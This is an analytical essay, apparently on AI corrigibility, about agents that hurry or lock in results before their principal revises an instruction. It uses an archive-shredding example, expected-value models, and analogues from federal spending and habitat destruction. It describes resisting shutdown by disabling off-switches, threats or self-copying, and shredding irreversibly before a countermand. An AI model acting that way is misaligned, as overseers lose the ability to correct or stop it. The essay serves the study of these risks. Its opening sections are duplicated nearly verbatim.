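# Agents that hurry to finish before their principal changes their mind

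## The agent, the principal and the instruction that may change

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Its principal is the person or body whose instructions it has to follow. Principals change their minds, sometimes halfway through a job, and an agent that can foresee this has a reason to behave differently from one that takes its instructions as final. It may work faster, do the irreversible parts first, or arrange things so that turning back is harder than going on. This problem is related to the better-known worry that AI systems might resist being switched off, but an agent that finishes before anyone tries to switch it off has no need to resist.

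Suppose a firm has 500 boxes of old paper. On Monday morning the owner tells an agent that runs a scanner and a shredder to scan everything and shred the originals, which will take about a week. She may change her mind midweek, perhaps because her lawyer tells her that some of the contracts are valid only on paper. Scanning is reversible, since anyone can delete a file. Shredding is an irreversible step, an action whose effects nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense. Her instruction lets the agent either scan the whole archive before shredding any of it or shred each box as soon as it is scanned. If she never changes her mind, the result is much the same. If she changes it on Wednesday evening, an agent that shreds as it goes will already have destroyed about half the originals, while one that scans everything first will have destroyed none.

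A principal may change their mind even if the original instruction was a good one. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) points out that developers might build agents that serve what people want now, only for people to want something else later. The agents would then keep serving the old wants, and might be hard to redirect.

### Revisions and responses to them

A revision is any later change the principal makes to what the agent is to do. The owner might order the agent to stop, give it a new instruction to go on scanning but keep the paper, or have a technician change its goal from clearing the archive to preserving it. Judged by the original goal, changing the goal is worse than stopping the agent, because a stop order leaves some boxes unshredded, while a changed goal leaves a capable machine working to preserve the archive. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial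 agents pursue power by default?*, uses the stock example of a powerful agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it comes to want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips.

New instructions are harder to classify, because whether they threaten the agent's goal depends on what the goal is. If the goal is to do whatever the owner currently wants, "keep the originals" is information about how to succeed, as a new address is to a taxi driver. If the goal is to empty the boxes, the same instruction is an obstacle.

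An agent that expects an unwelcome revision can try to prevent it. Thornley lists ways advanced agents might do this, including disabling an off-switch, making threats and copying themselves to new servers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the more general point that such an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goal as part of the environment to be shaped. The agent can also outrun the owner, leaving her free to say what she likes but shredding the paper before she speaks. Or it can use lock-in, which means making a later revision more expensive or less attractive to the principal. For instance, it could give up the lease on the storage room on Tuesday, so that keeping the paper would mean renting somewhere new. The discussion below covers outrunning and lock-in, and prevention where it bears on them.

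In Thornley's basic formal model, an agent with a shutdown button can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. These options differ only in how likely they make a press. By stipulation, they do not affect what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed. An agent that outruns its owner does not change the chance that she calls a halt, but it does change how much is left to save when she does. Thornley's theorems concern when agents will try to prevent or cause a press, so they do not by themselves establish when an agent will hurry.

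Hurrying also takes less power than disabling an off-switch. Thornley contrasts agents that could disable their own off-switch with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. The archive agent may fall between these cases. It knows that the owner can stop it, and it cannot prevent this, but it controls the order in which it takes the boxes.

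An agent that accepts correction is usually called "corrigible", but the published definitions rule out preventing correction more clearly than they rule out acting before it arrives. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) applies the word to a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires the system to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says the agent should feel no pressure to interfere when its operators try to modify, impede or halt it. An agent that shreds documents on Tuesday because it expects a countermand on Wednesday has followed every instruction it received, influenced none of them, and will stop at once when told to. Read literally, Carey and Everitt's definition permits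 this, and the other two are open to interpretation. The word needs a wider sense here, in which a corrigible agent accepts correction and does not try to prevent it or to finish before it arrives.

### Hurrying and its look-alikes

An agent hurries when it works faster, or in a different order, because the principal may revise the instruction, rather than because the task is urgent. An onlooker cannot see the agent's reason, so someone who finds the shredder running in the archive on Tuesday cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is hurrying.

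The agent may be shredding as it goes for efficiency, perhaps because the room is small and this keeps the floor clear. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) gives general reasons for speed that don't depend on the principal changing their mind. The sooner an agent improves its methods, the longer it benefits from them. The sooner it acquires a resource, the longer it can use it and the better its chance of getting it before a rival does. The agent may also be obeying a deadline, if the owner said that the room must be empty by Thursday. Or it may be careless, and have started shredding without considering that anyone could want the paper back.

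These agents differ in how they would behave if their expectations were different. Suppose the owner credibly tells the agent that her decision is final. An agent that was hurrying to finish before she changed her mind no longer has a reason to shred early, so it goes back to whatever order suits the work. The efficient agent still shreds early because the floor is still small, and the agent with a deadline does the same unless somebody moves the deadline. The careless agent also continues, because it never considered that the owner might change her mind. The harm to the owner can be the same in every case, which is one reason the shredded paper is poor evidence of motive.

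### Expected value, discounting and reward

An agent "has a reason" to hurry if hurrying serves its ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines an agent as instrumentally rational insofar as it adopts suitable means to its ends. The standard way to make this exact is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

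Suppose, with invented figures, that the archive agent wants to scan and shred as many boxes as possible by Friday night, and that there is a 30 per cent chance the owner will order it on Wednesday evening to keep whatever paper is left. If it scans everything first and shreds on Friday, it finishes 500 boxes if she doesn't change her mind and none if she does, an expected 350. If it works box by box, switching between machines slows it to 90 boxes a day. It then finishes 450 boxes if she doesn't change her mind and 270 if she does, an expected 396. The agent therefore does better on average by working box by box, even though that method is slower.

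For a chance *p* of revision, the gain from going box by box is

270*p* − 50(1 − *p*).

The subtracted term is the work lost to switching in the weeks when the owner stays firm. The other term is the benefit, which comes entirely from the weeks when she wanted the paper kept. The two are equal when the chance that she changes her mind is about 16 per cent. An agent with this goal does the sensible thing and scans first when the chance is lower than that, and hurries when it is higher.

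In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that capable systems will be pushed toward maximising expected value (philosophers usually say expected utility, and call the scoring of outcomes a utility function). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and a system able to inspect and improve itself would want to remove such faults. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected value, but calls the assumption substantive and is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce such agents. It is safest to treat the assumption as a modelling choice.

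Two more terms recur in these models. Discounting means counting later results for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a box finished tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a box finished today, and one finished the day after is worth 0.81. An agent that discounts will prefer to finish early even if its principal never changes her mind, so this preference alone does not count as hurrying. A reward function is the rule developers use in training to assign a number to what an agent does. Thornley distinguishes the reward function from the trained agent's preferences. Giving a machine a point for each shredded box does not guarantee that it will end up pursuing shredded boxes.

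### From keeping a goal to acting before it changes

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) gives the best-known argument that agents will care about revisions at all. The argument concerns changes to an agent's goal. An agent compares possible futures using its current goal, but what it does in those futures will depend on the goal it has then. If somebody changes the goal in between, the agent's later actions will serve a different end and will usually achieve less as measured by the current goal. An action that preserves the goal will therefore usually score higher than one that lets it change. This reasoning applies whatever the goal is, so Omohundro expects almost all such systems to protect their goals.

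His usual example is a robot built to win chess games. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. In the talk he described a worse case, in which an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to burn books.

Omohundro allows that an agent might sometimes accept changes to its goals. Its goal might refer to itself in such a way that only changing the goal would satisfy it. The agent might delete part of a goal that takes up too much storage and is unlikely ever to matter. It might also adopt a taste for retaliation and let others see it, to deter them. In the 2013 essay, he adds that a system close to ruin might accept payment for altering its goals, and that a defeated one would prefer partial changes to destruction. None of these cases closely resembles that of an owner who decides to keep her contracts.

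The same reasoning that leads the chess robot to guard its goal leads an agent that cannot guard its goal to hurry. Suppose the archive agent cannot stop the technician from changing its goal on Wednesday evening. Its present goal governs what it does only until then, so it has reason to finish whatever serves that goal beforehand, as long as it expects to lose less by hurrying than by waiting. The order of its steps also matters, because results that the owner can easily reverse may not survive the change, while results she cannot reverse will. The agent therefore turns to the shredder, since she cannot restore what it destroys.

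*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) reports a simulation in which an expected change of goal alters present choices in this way. Ordinary optimising agents in a toy world could make an investment that brought returns over time, but they did so only if they could at least break even, after discounting, before an update to their reward function arrived. In the archive, such an agent would not spend Monday building a paper feeder that took until Friday to make up for the time spent on it. The paper contrasts these agents with one designed to plan as if its reward function would never change, even though its model of the world accurately includes the coming change. It compares this agent to a well-run government office that keeps granting solar-panel subsidies under the current policy until a new one takes effect. An agent that plans this way has no reason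 to hurry. The incentive to hurry comes from planning around the expected revision, so intelligence or foresight alone does not create it.

### What the step assumes

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but does not press the button. By the second day she no longer has the goal, so a half-painted wall frustrates no goal of hers, and they argue that she was never irrational. Defending the paper online, Southan granted that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and claimed only that dropping it breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. A critic in the same discussion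 replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and is passing up a necessary means.

Another participant distinguished two kinds of agent that people tend to confuse when they talk about an agent's "goal". The first kind maximises the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and *V*ₜ is the measure of value the agent holds at that time, so it judges the whole future by the goal it has today. The second maximises the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), so it judges each moment by the goal it will have then. An archive agent of the first kind shreds on Tuesday, while one of the second kind that expects to care about preserving paper by Friday would count that shredding as a loss. The same participant noted that the second kind also has a defect, because given the chance it would immediately rewrite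 itself to want something very easy.

The critic seems to me to have the better of the exchange about Marian, but little hangs on it here.

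## The agent, the principal and the instruction that may change

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Its principal is the person or body whose instructions it has to follow. Principals change their minds, sometimes halfway through a job, and an agent that can foresee this has a reason to behave differently from one that takes its instructions as final. It may work faster, do the irreversible parts first, or arrange things so that turning back is harder than going on. This problem is related to the better-known worry that AI systems might resist shutdown, but an agent that finishes before anyone tries to stop it has no need to resist.

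Suppose a firm has 500 boxes of old paper. On Monday morning the owner tells an agent to scan everything and shred the originals, which will take about a week. She may change her mind midweek, perhaps because her lawyer tells her that some of the contracts are valid only on paper. Scanning is reversible, since anyone can delete a file. Shredding is an irreversible step, meaning one that nobody can practically undo. Her instruction leaves the order open, so the agent can scan the whole archive before shredding any of it, or shred each box right after scanning it. If she never changes her mind, the order makes little difference. If she changes it on Wednesday evening, she will have lost about half her archive if the agent has been shredding each box as it goes, and nothing if it has been scanning everything first.

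People may change their minds even when their original order was a good one. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) points out that developers might build agents that serve what people want now, but people might later want something else. The agents would then keep serving the old wants and might be hard to redirect.

### Revisions and responses to them

A revision is any later change by the principal to what the agent is to do. The owner might order the agent to stop, or give it a new instruction to go on scanning but keep the paper. She might also have a technician change the agent's goal itself, from clearing the archive to preserving it. Judged by the original goal, a changed goal is worse than a stop order, because a stop order leaves some boxes unshredded, while a changed goal leaves a capable machine working to preserve the archive. Tarsney (2025), in *Will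 artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the stock example of a powerful agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it comes to want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips.

New instructions are harder to classify, because whether one threatens the agent's goal depends on what the goal is. If the goal is to do whatever the owner currently wants, "keep the originals" is information about how to succeed, like a new address for a taxi driver. But if the goal is to empty the boxes, the same instruction is an obstacle.

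An agent that expects an unwelcome revision can try to prevent it. Thornley lists ways in which advanced agents might do so, including disabling an off-switch, making threats and copying themselves to new servers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes such an agent more generally as treating the people who set and enforce its goal as one more part of the environment that it can shape. The agent can also outrun the owner by shredding before she speaks, while leaving her free to say what she likes. Or it can use lock-in, which means making a later revision more expensive or less attractive to the principal. For instance, it could give up the lease on the storage room on Tuesday, so that keeping the paper would mean renting somewhere new. What follows covers outrunning and lock-in, and discusses prevention where it bears on them.

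In Thornley's basic setting, an agent with a shutdown button can leave the button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The setting stipulates that these options affect only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is or isn't pressed. Outrunning instead leaves the probability that the owner calls a halt unchanged, but changes how much is left to save when she does. So Thornley's theorems, which concern when agents will try to prevent or cause the press, do not by themselves establish when an agent will hurry.

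Hurrying also takes less power than disabling an off-switch. Thornley contrasts agents that could disable their own off-switch with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. The archive agent may fall between these cases. It knows that the owner can stop it and can't prevent that, but it controls the order in which it takes the boxes.

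An agent that accepts correction is usually called "corrigible", but the published definitions cover agents that prevent correction better than agents that act before it arrives. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, require it to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. *Corrigibility*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, requires that the agent have no incentive to interfere when its operators try to modify, impede or halt it. Suppose an agent shreds documents on Tuesday because it expects its owner to countermand the instruction on Wednesday. It has followed every instruction it received, influenced none of them, and will stop as soon as the owner tells it to. The agent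 is corrigible under the literal wording of Carey and Everitt's definition, and its status under the other two is debatable. The word therefore needs a wider sense here, in which a corrigible agent accepts correction and does not try to prevent it or finish before it arrives.

### Hurrying and its look-alikes

Hurrying means working faster, or in a different order, because the principal may revise the instruction, and not because the task itself is urgent. The definition depends on the agent's reason, which an onlooker cannot see. Someone who finds the shredder running in the archive on Tuesday cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is hurrying.

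The agent may simply be efficient, for example if the room is small and shredding as it goes keeps the floor clear. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) gives general reasons for speed that are unrelated to whether a principal might change their mind. An agent that improves its methods sooner benefits from them for longer. Acquiring a resource sooner also gives it more time to use the resource and a better chance of getting it before a rival does. The agent may also be obeying a deadline, if the owner said that the room must be empty by Thursday. Or it may be careless, and have started shredding without considering that anyone could want the paper back.

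These agents differ in how they would behave if their expectations changed. Suppose the owner credibly tells the agent that her decision is final. An agent that was hurrying no longer has a reason to shred early, so it goes back to whatever order suits the work. The efficient agent still shreds early because the floor is still small. The agent with a deadline does too, unless somebody moves the deadline. The careless agent also carries on, because it never considered that the owner might change her mind. The harm to the owner can be the same in every case, which is one reason the shredded paper is poor evidence of the agent's motive.

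### Expected value, discounting and reward

An agent "has a reason" to hurry, in the sense used here, if hurrying is a suitable means to its ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines an agent as instrumentally rational insofar as it adopts such means. The standard way to make this exact is to calculate the expected value of each action, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and then to choose the action with the highest total.

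Suppose the archive agent's goal is to scan and shred as many boxes as possible by Friday night, and there is a 30 per cent chance that on Wednesday evening the owner will order it to keep whatever paper is left. If it scans everything first and shreds on Friday, it finishes 500 boxes if she stays firm and none if she changes her mind, an expected 350. If it scans and shreds each box before starting the next, it loses time switching between machines and finishes only 90 boxes a day. That gives 450 boxes if she stays firm and 270 if she changes her mind, an expected 396. Going box by box therefore has the higher expected total, even though it is slower.

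For a chance *p* of revision, the gain from going box by box is

270*p* − 50(1 − *p*).

The subtracted term is the work lost to switching in the weeks when the owner stays firm. The other term is the benefit, which comes entirely from the weeks when she decides to keep the paper. The two are equal when the chance that she decides to keep it is about 16 per cent. An agent with this goal scans first if the chance is lower and hurries if it is higher.

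Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the year before, argues that capable systems will come under pressure to maximise expected value. Philosophers usually call this expected utility, and call the scoring of outcomes a utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its energy, and a system able to inspect and improve itself would have reason to remove such faults. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected value, but calls the assumption substantive and is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce such agents. It is safest to treat the assumption as a modelling choice.

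Discounting means valuing later results less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a box finished tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a box finished today, and one finished the day after is worth 0.81. An agent that discounts will prefer to finish early even if its principal never changes her mind, so this kind of impatience alone is not hurrying in the sense used here. A reward function is the rule developers use in training to assign a number to what an agent does. Thornley distinguishes the reward function from the preferences of the trained agent. The distinction matters here because a machine given a point for each shredded box may not end up pursuing shredded boxes.

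### From keeping a goal to acting before it changes

The best-known argument that agents will care about revisions comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and concerns changes to an agent's goal. An agent compares possible futures using its current goal, but its actions in those futures will depend on the goal it has then. If somebody changes the goal in between, the agent's later actions will serve the new goal and will usually achieve less by the standard of the current one. An action that preserves the current goal will therefore usually score higher than one that lets it change. This reasoning does not depend on what the goal is, so Omohundro expects almost all such agents to protect their goals.

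His usual example is a robot whose only aim is to win games of chess. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. In the talk he described a worse case, in which a book-loving agent acquires the goal of burning books because an arsonist suggests it.

Omohundro allows exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own goal and can be satisfied only by a change to that goal. It might delete part of a goal that takes up too much storage and is unlikely ever to matter. It might adopt a visible taste for retaliation to deter others. In the 2013 essay he adds that agents might bargain under pressure. A system with very few resources might accept payment for altering its goals, and a defeated one would prefer partial changes to destruction. None of these cases closely resembles that of an owner who decides to keep her contracts.

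An agent that cannot protect its goal has reason to hurry. Suppose the technician is coming on Wednesday evening to change the archive agent's goal, and the agent cannot prevent it. Its present goal governs what it does only until then, so it has reason to do what that goal favours before the technician arrives, as long as it expects to lose less by hurrying than by waiting. It also has reason to take irreversible steps first, because after the change the owner may undo results that are easy to reverse. The same reasoning leads the chess robot to guard its goal and the archive agent to use the shredder before Wednesday evening.

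*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a simulation in which an expected change of goal alters present choices in a similar way. Ordinary optimising agents in a toy world would make an investment only if they could at least break even, after discounting, before their reward function was updated. In the archive, such an agent would not spend Monday building a paper feeder that would take until Friday to save the time spent building it. The paper contrasts these agents with one that accurately predicts the change but plans as if its reward function would never change, like a well-run government office that goes on granting solar-panel subsidies under the current policy until a new one takes effect. This agent has no reason to hurry, because it does not use its forecast of the change when it plans.

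### What the step assumes

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject a premise of the argument, that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button that day. She paints on the first day but does not press the button. By the second day she no longer has the goal, so leaving the wall half-painted frustrates no goal of hers. On their account, she is never irrational. Defending the paper online, Southan granted that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and claimed only that instrumental rationality does not forbid dropping it. A critic answered that Marian goes wrong when she decides against pressing the button, because she still wants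 the wall blue and is passing up a necessary means.

Another participant in that discussion distinguished two kinds of agent that people tend to conflate when they talk about goals. If *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and *V*ₜ is the measure of value the agent holds at that time, the first kind maximises the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ), so it judges the whole future by the goal it has today. The second maximises the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), so it judges each moment by the goal it will have then. An archive agent of the first kind shreds on Tuesday. One of the second kind that expects to care about preserving paper by Friday would count Tuesday's shredding as a loss. The same participant noted that the second kind also has a defect, because it would immediately rewrite itself to want something very easy if given the chance.

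The critic seems to have the stronger argument about Marian, but that matters less here than one might expect. An agent that shreds on Tuesday still has its goal on Tuesday, and shredding is a means to that goal. Pursuing a goal hard while one has it is not irrational, even if it is never irrational to abandon one.

A more damaging objection is that the agent may also value other things. Omohundro's chess robot turns against its makers because its utility function contains only chess, and Omohundro describes such drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this objection to the parallel argument that agents will preserve themselves. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Even if staying switched on would help with one goal, it may not help with the whole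 set, and nobody can tell whether it would without assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one weighs. Thorstad is writing about resistance to shutdown, which some language models have shown in tests, but the same objection applies to hurrying.

The archive figures show how much it matters. Suppose the agent still wants boxes finished, but subtracts a weight *w* for every box it has shredded that the owner turns out to want. The gain from going box by box becomes

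270*p*(1 − *w*) − 50(1 − *p*).

If the chance of revision is 30 per cent, a weight of about 0.57 is enough to make the agent go back to scanning first. At a weight of one, going box by box is never the better choice, however likely a revision is. This works only if the weight is on what the principal comes to want. An agent devoted to carrying out Monday's instruction to the letter gives no weight in advance to what she wants on Wednesday, so it will hurry exactly as much as an agent that cares only about empty boxes.

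## How the chance of revision changes the best speed

In the archive example, the owner could change her mind only on Wednesday evening. In most jobs a revision can come at any time, and the simplest model of this uses a constant revision rate, *h*. In each short interval *dt*, a revision arrives with probability *h*·*dt* if none has arrived yet. The probability that the agent is still working to its original instruction at time *t* is then e^(−*ht*). At a rate of 0.4 a week, the agent has a 67 per cent chance of getting through the first week without a revision. If it does, its chance of getting through the second is also 67 per cent, because the rate doesn't depend on how long the agent has already worked. The average wait for a revision is 1/*h*, which here is two and a half weeks.

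The same formula appears in the economics of people who do not know how long they will live. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted the satisfaction from future consumption by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Ordinary impatience at a rate *r* multiplies satisfaction at time *t* by e^(−*rt*). A constant death rate *h* multiplies it again by e^(−*ht*), so the person discounts at the combined rate ρ = *r* + *h*. An agent that gets nothing once a revision arrives discounts in the same way, with the rate of revision in place of the death rate.

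The rate need not be constant. *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011) uses a formula in which the death rate rises from about 0.8 per cent a year at age 65 to about 19 per cent at 95. The rate at which an owner changes her mind may well fall instead, with most changes coming in the first few days. In either case, the rate accumulated up to time *t* replaces *ht*.

### A job that pays only when finished

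Suppose the agent does the whole job at speed *s*, so that it takes 1/*s* weeks, and a speed of one means a week. Finishing is worth *V* by the standard of the agent's goal. Working at speed *s* costs *c*·*s*, perhaps for extra machines, and the agent pays this at the start whatever happens later. It is a sunk cost, meaning one that no later choice can recover. If a revision arrives before the job is done, the agent gets nothing for its work. Its expected payoff is

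*V*·e^(−ρ/*s*) − *c*·*s*.

Going faster shortens the time during which a revision can arrive, and it also costs more. At the best speed, the gain from a little more haste just equals its cost:

*V*·(ρ/*s*²)·e^(−ρ/*s*) = *c*.

If we write *x* for ρ/*s*, the condition becomes *x*²·e^(−*x*) = *c*ρ/*V*. This has two solutions, and the smaller one gives the maximum payoff. The best speed is then (*V*/*c*)·*x*·e^(−*x*), and the payoff at that speed is *V*·e^(−*x*)·(1 − *x*). As ρ rises from zero, *x* and the best speed both rise until *x* reaches one, at ρ = *V*/(e·*c*). The payoff there is zero, and for any higher ρ the agent does better not to start.

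With *V* = 100 and *c* = 10, the figures are as follows.

| Combined rate ρ (per week) | Best speed | Weeks to finish | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 80.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 57.9 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 0.38 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 0.30 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 0.28 | 7.5 |
| 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.27 | 0 |
| above 3.68 | job not started | – | 0 |

An agent with an ordinary impatience of 0.1 finishes in a little over seven days if its owner never revises anything, and in about three and a half days if she revises at a rate of 0.4 a week. The agent would have worked at a speed of 0.95 anyway, so only the increase above that is hurrying. Hurrying lowers the owner's chance of changing her mind before the job is done from 34 per cent to 18 per cent, even though the agent does nothing to interfere with her.

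The best speed rises most steeply when the risk of revision, ρ, is low. In that range, it is roughly the square root of *V*ρ/*c*. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 1.0 to the speed, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.3. An owner who rarely revises therefore cannot assume that the effect on her agent is negligible.

The agent gives up at high revision rates only because it incurs the cost of speed even if it doesn't finish. If it incurs the cost *c*·*s* only on finishing, its payoff is (*V* − *c*·*s*)·e^(−ρ/*s*), and the best speed is (√(ρ² + 4*V*ρ/*c*) − ρ)/2. At the lower rates, this speed is almost the same as before, 0.95 at ρ = 0.1 and 2.00 at ρ = 0.5. As ρ increases further, the speed keeps rising towards *V*/*c*, which is 10, and the agent never abandons the job.

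### When the agent knows the date

Suppose instead that the owner will certainly withdraw the job at a date the agent knows. If the date is two weeks off, an agent with an impatience of 0.1 works at its ordinary speed of 0.95, because that is fast enough to finish in time. A random revision with the same average wait would raise its speed to 2.13. If the date is half a week off, the agent works at exactly 2, compared with 3.35 under the equivalent random risk. If the date is a fifth of a week off, it works at 5 and still benefits substantially, whereas the equivalent random risk would have deterred it from starting. So a known date has no effect on an agent with time to spare, but it can make one that is short of time work faster than any constant revision rate would.

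The agent can rush even when a revision is uncertain. When the owner is due to review the job in half a week, the agent rushes to finish before the review if it thinks the chance of an unwelcome decision is above about 6 per cent.

Economists who study oil and minerals have also compared known and unknown dates, with less uniform results. In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) considered a resource that a new technology will one day replace. They found that in many circumstances, uncertainty about when the technology will arrive speeds up early extraction if the initial stock is small but slows it if the stock is large.

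US federal agencies face a known deadline. Most of their discretionary budgets lapse on 30 September, and they lose whatever they have not committed by then. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 per cent of the spending, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that at 9 p.m. every 30 September he would get a call from the East Coast, where the fiscal year had just ended, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left. Consistent with his account, spending on contracts under $100,000 rises by 75 per cent in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the year.

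In Liebman and Mahoney's model, the lapse date at first makes agencies spend more slowly. Because an agency does not know what needs will come up, it holds money in reserve early in the year. Near the end of the year, the reserve is about to become worthless, so the agency spends it even on things worth less than they cost the public. An agent might show this pattern if it has a fixed budget with several possible uses, but not if it does a single job at a single speed.

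They measured the rush's effect on quality using 686 large information-technology projects, worth $130 billion, which the government rated from 0 to 10. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating, depending on which other factors the analysis held constant. A few large failures account for much of this gap. Weighted by spending, 49 per cent of last-week projects fell in the bottom two of five rating bands, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. When each project counts equally, the shares were 10.6 and 5.7 per cent. The gap comes from the assessments of the agencies' chief information officers, since the scores for cost and punctuality alone show no clear difference.

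Officials who put things off might also do worse work, which would produce the same pattern even if haste had no effect. But when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office, they found a similar fall in quality, though they could identify the office for only 41 per cent of projects. The Department of Justice provides stronger evidence. It is allowed to carry unspent technology money into the following year, and its technology spending shows no spike in September and no drop in quality. That is what one would expect if officials rush because the money is about to lapse, though the evidence on quality comes from a single agency with few contracts. A contract signed on the last evening also commits the government afterwards, so the rush involves some lock-in as well as speed.

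### Finished parts, and which to do first

In the basic model a revision costs the agent everything. Suppose instead that each box counts as soon as the agent has finished it, and that the owner cannot take it back. The expected payoff becomes

*V*·(*s*/ρ)·(1 − e^(−ρ/*s*)) − *c*·*s*.

With the same figures, the best speed is 0.67 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.41 at ρ = 0.5. The agent is slower in both cases because it no longer has to wait until the end for its reward, but the added risk still doubles its speed. Letting the agent keep its partial progress therefore does not remove the incentive to hurry. At higher rates, the best speed peaks at about 3 when ρ is about 5.4, then declines gradually to zero at ρ = 10, so the agent no longer suddenly refuses the job.

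An agent can also respond by changing the order of its steps. Suppose a step takes time *t* and has a value *v* that survives a revision. Comparing the two possible orders for any pair of steps shows that the one with the larger

*v*/(e^(ρ*t*) − 1)

should come first. At low rates this amounts to ranking steps by value per unit of time. At higher rates long steps lose ground to short ones. For instance, an agent with a five-day step worth 60 and a one-day step worth 10 starts with the long one if ρ is below about 9 per cent a day, and with the short one if it is higher.

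Reversible steps rank low because a revision may erase their value. So if two orders take equally long and end in the same place, any revision rate above zero puts the irreversible step first. The archive agent's threshold of 16 per cent came entirely from the time lost switching machines.

Forest owners in North Carolina had an irreversible step that they could bring forward. The Endangered Species Act forbids an owner to damage the habitat of a listed species that lives on the land, but leaves the owner free to fell the trees before it moves in. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, reasoned that an owner will fell early when

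γ·δ·(*B*_D − *B*_A) > *C*_D.

Here γ is the chance that woodpeckers arrive and δ the chance that the authorities notice them. *B*_D is what the owner gets by felling freely, *B*_A is what the land yields under the restrictions, and *C*_D is the cost of felling before the trees are ready. The product γδ corresponds to the chance of revision in the archive.

Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private forest plots that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, using the number of woodpecker colonies nearby as a measure of the risk. Owners felled 32 per cent of the plots between the surveys. The estimated chance of felling a 50-year-old stand was 44.1 per cent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 per cent with 171. Going from a low to a high density of colonies also lowered the age of the trees at felling by 2.5 to 3.3 years. They think it more plausible that a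 few owners felled much earlier than that all owners felled slightly earlier. If a tenth of owners felled at 40 years instead of 70, the average age would fall by three years.

These effects are modest, and the count of colonies within five miles, the closest measure of risk in the study, was not statistically significant. The study also could not identify plots where the law already prohibited felling, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders provides independent evidence of the motive. It told developers that the surest protection was to keep their land uninhabitable for protected species, and called this the "scorched earth" technique.

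Early felling mostly harmed the woodpeckers. Southern pine grown purely for timber is best felled at 30 to 35 years, so an owner who cut old trees early lost little money and might gain some. Lueck and Michael estimate that early felling removed between about 5,000 and 15,000 acres of mature pine, enough in ideal conditions for 25 to 76 colonies. For comparison, private land in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, had 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

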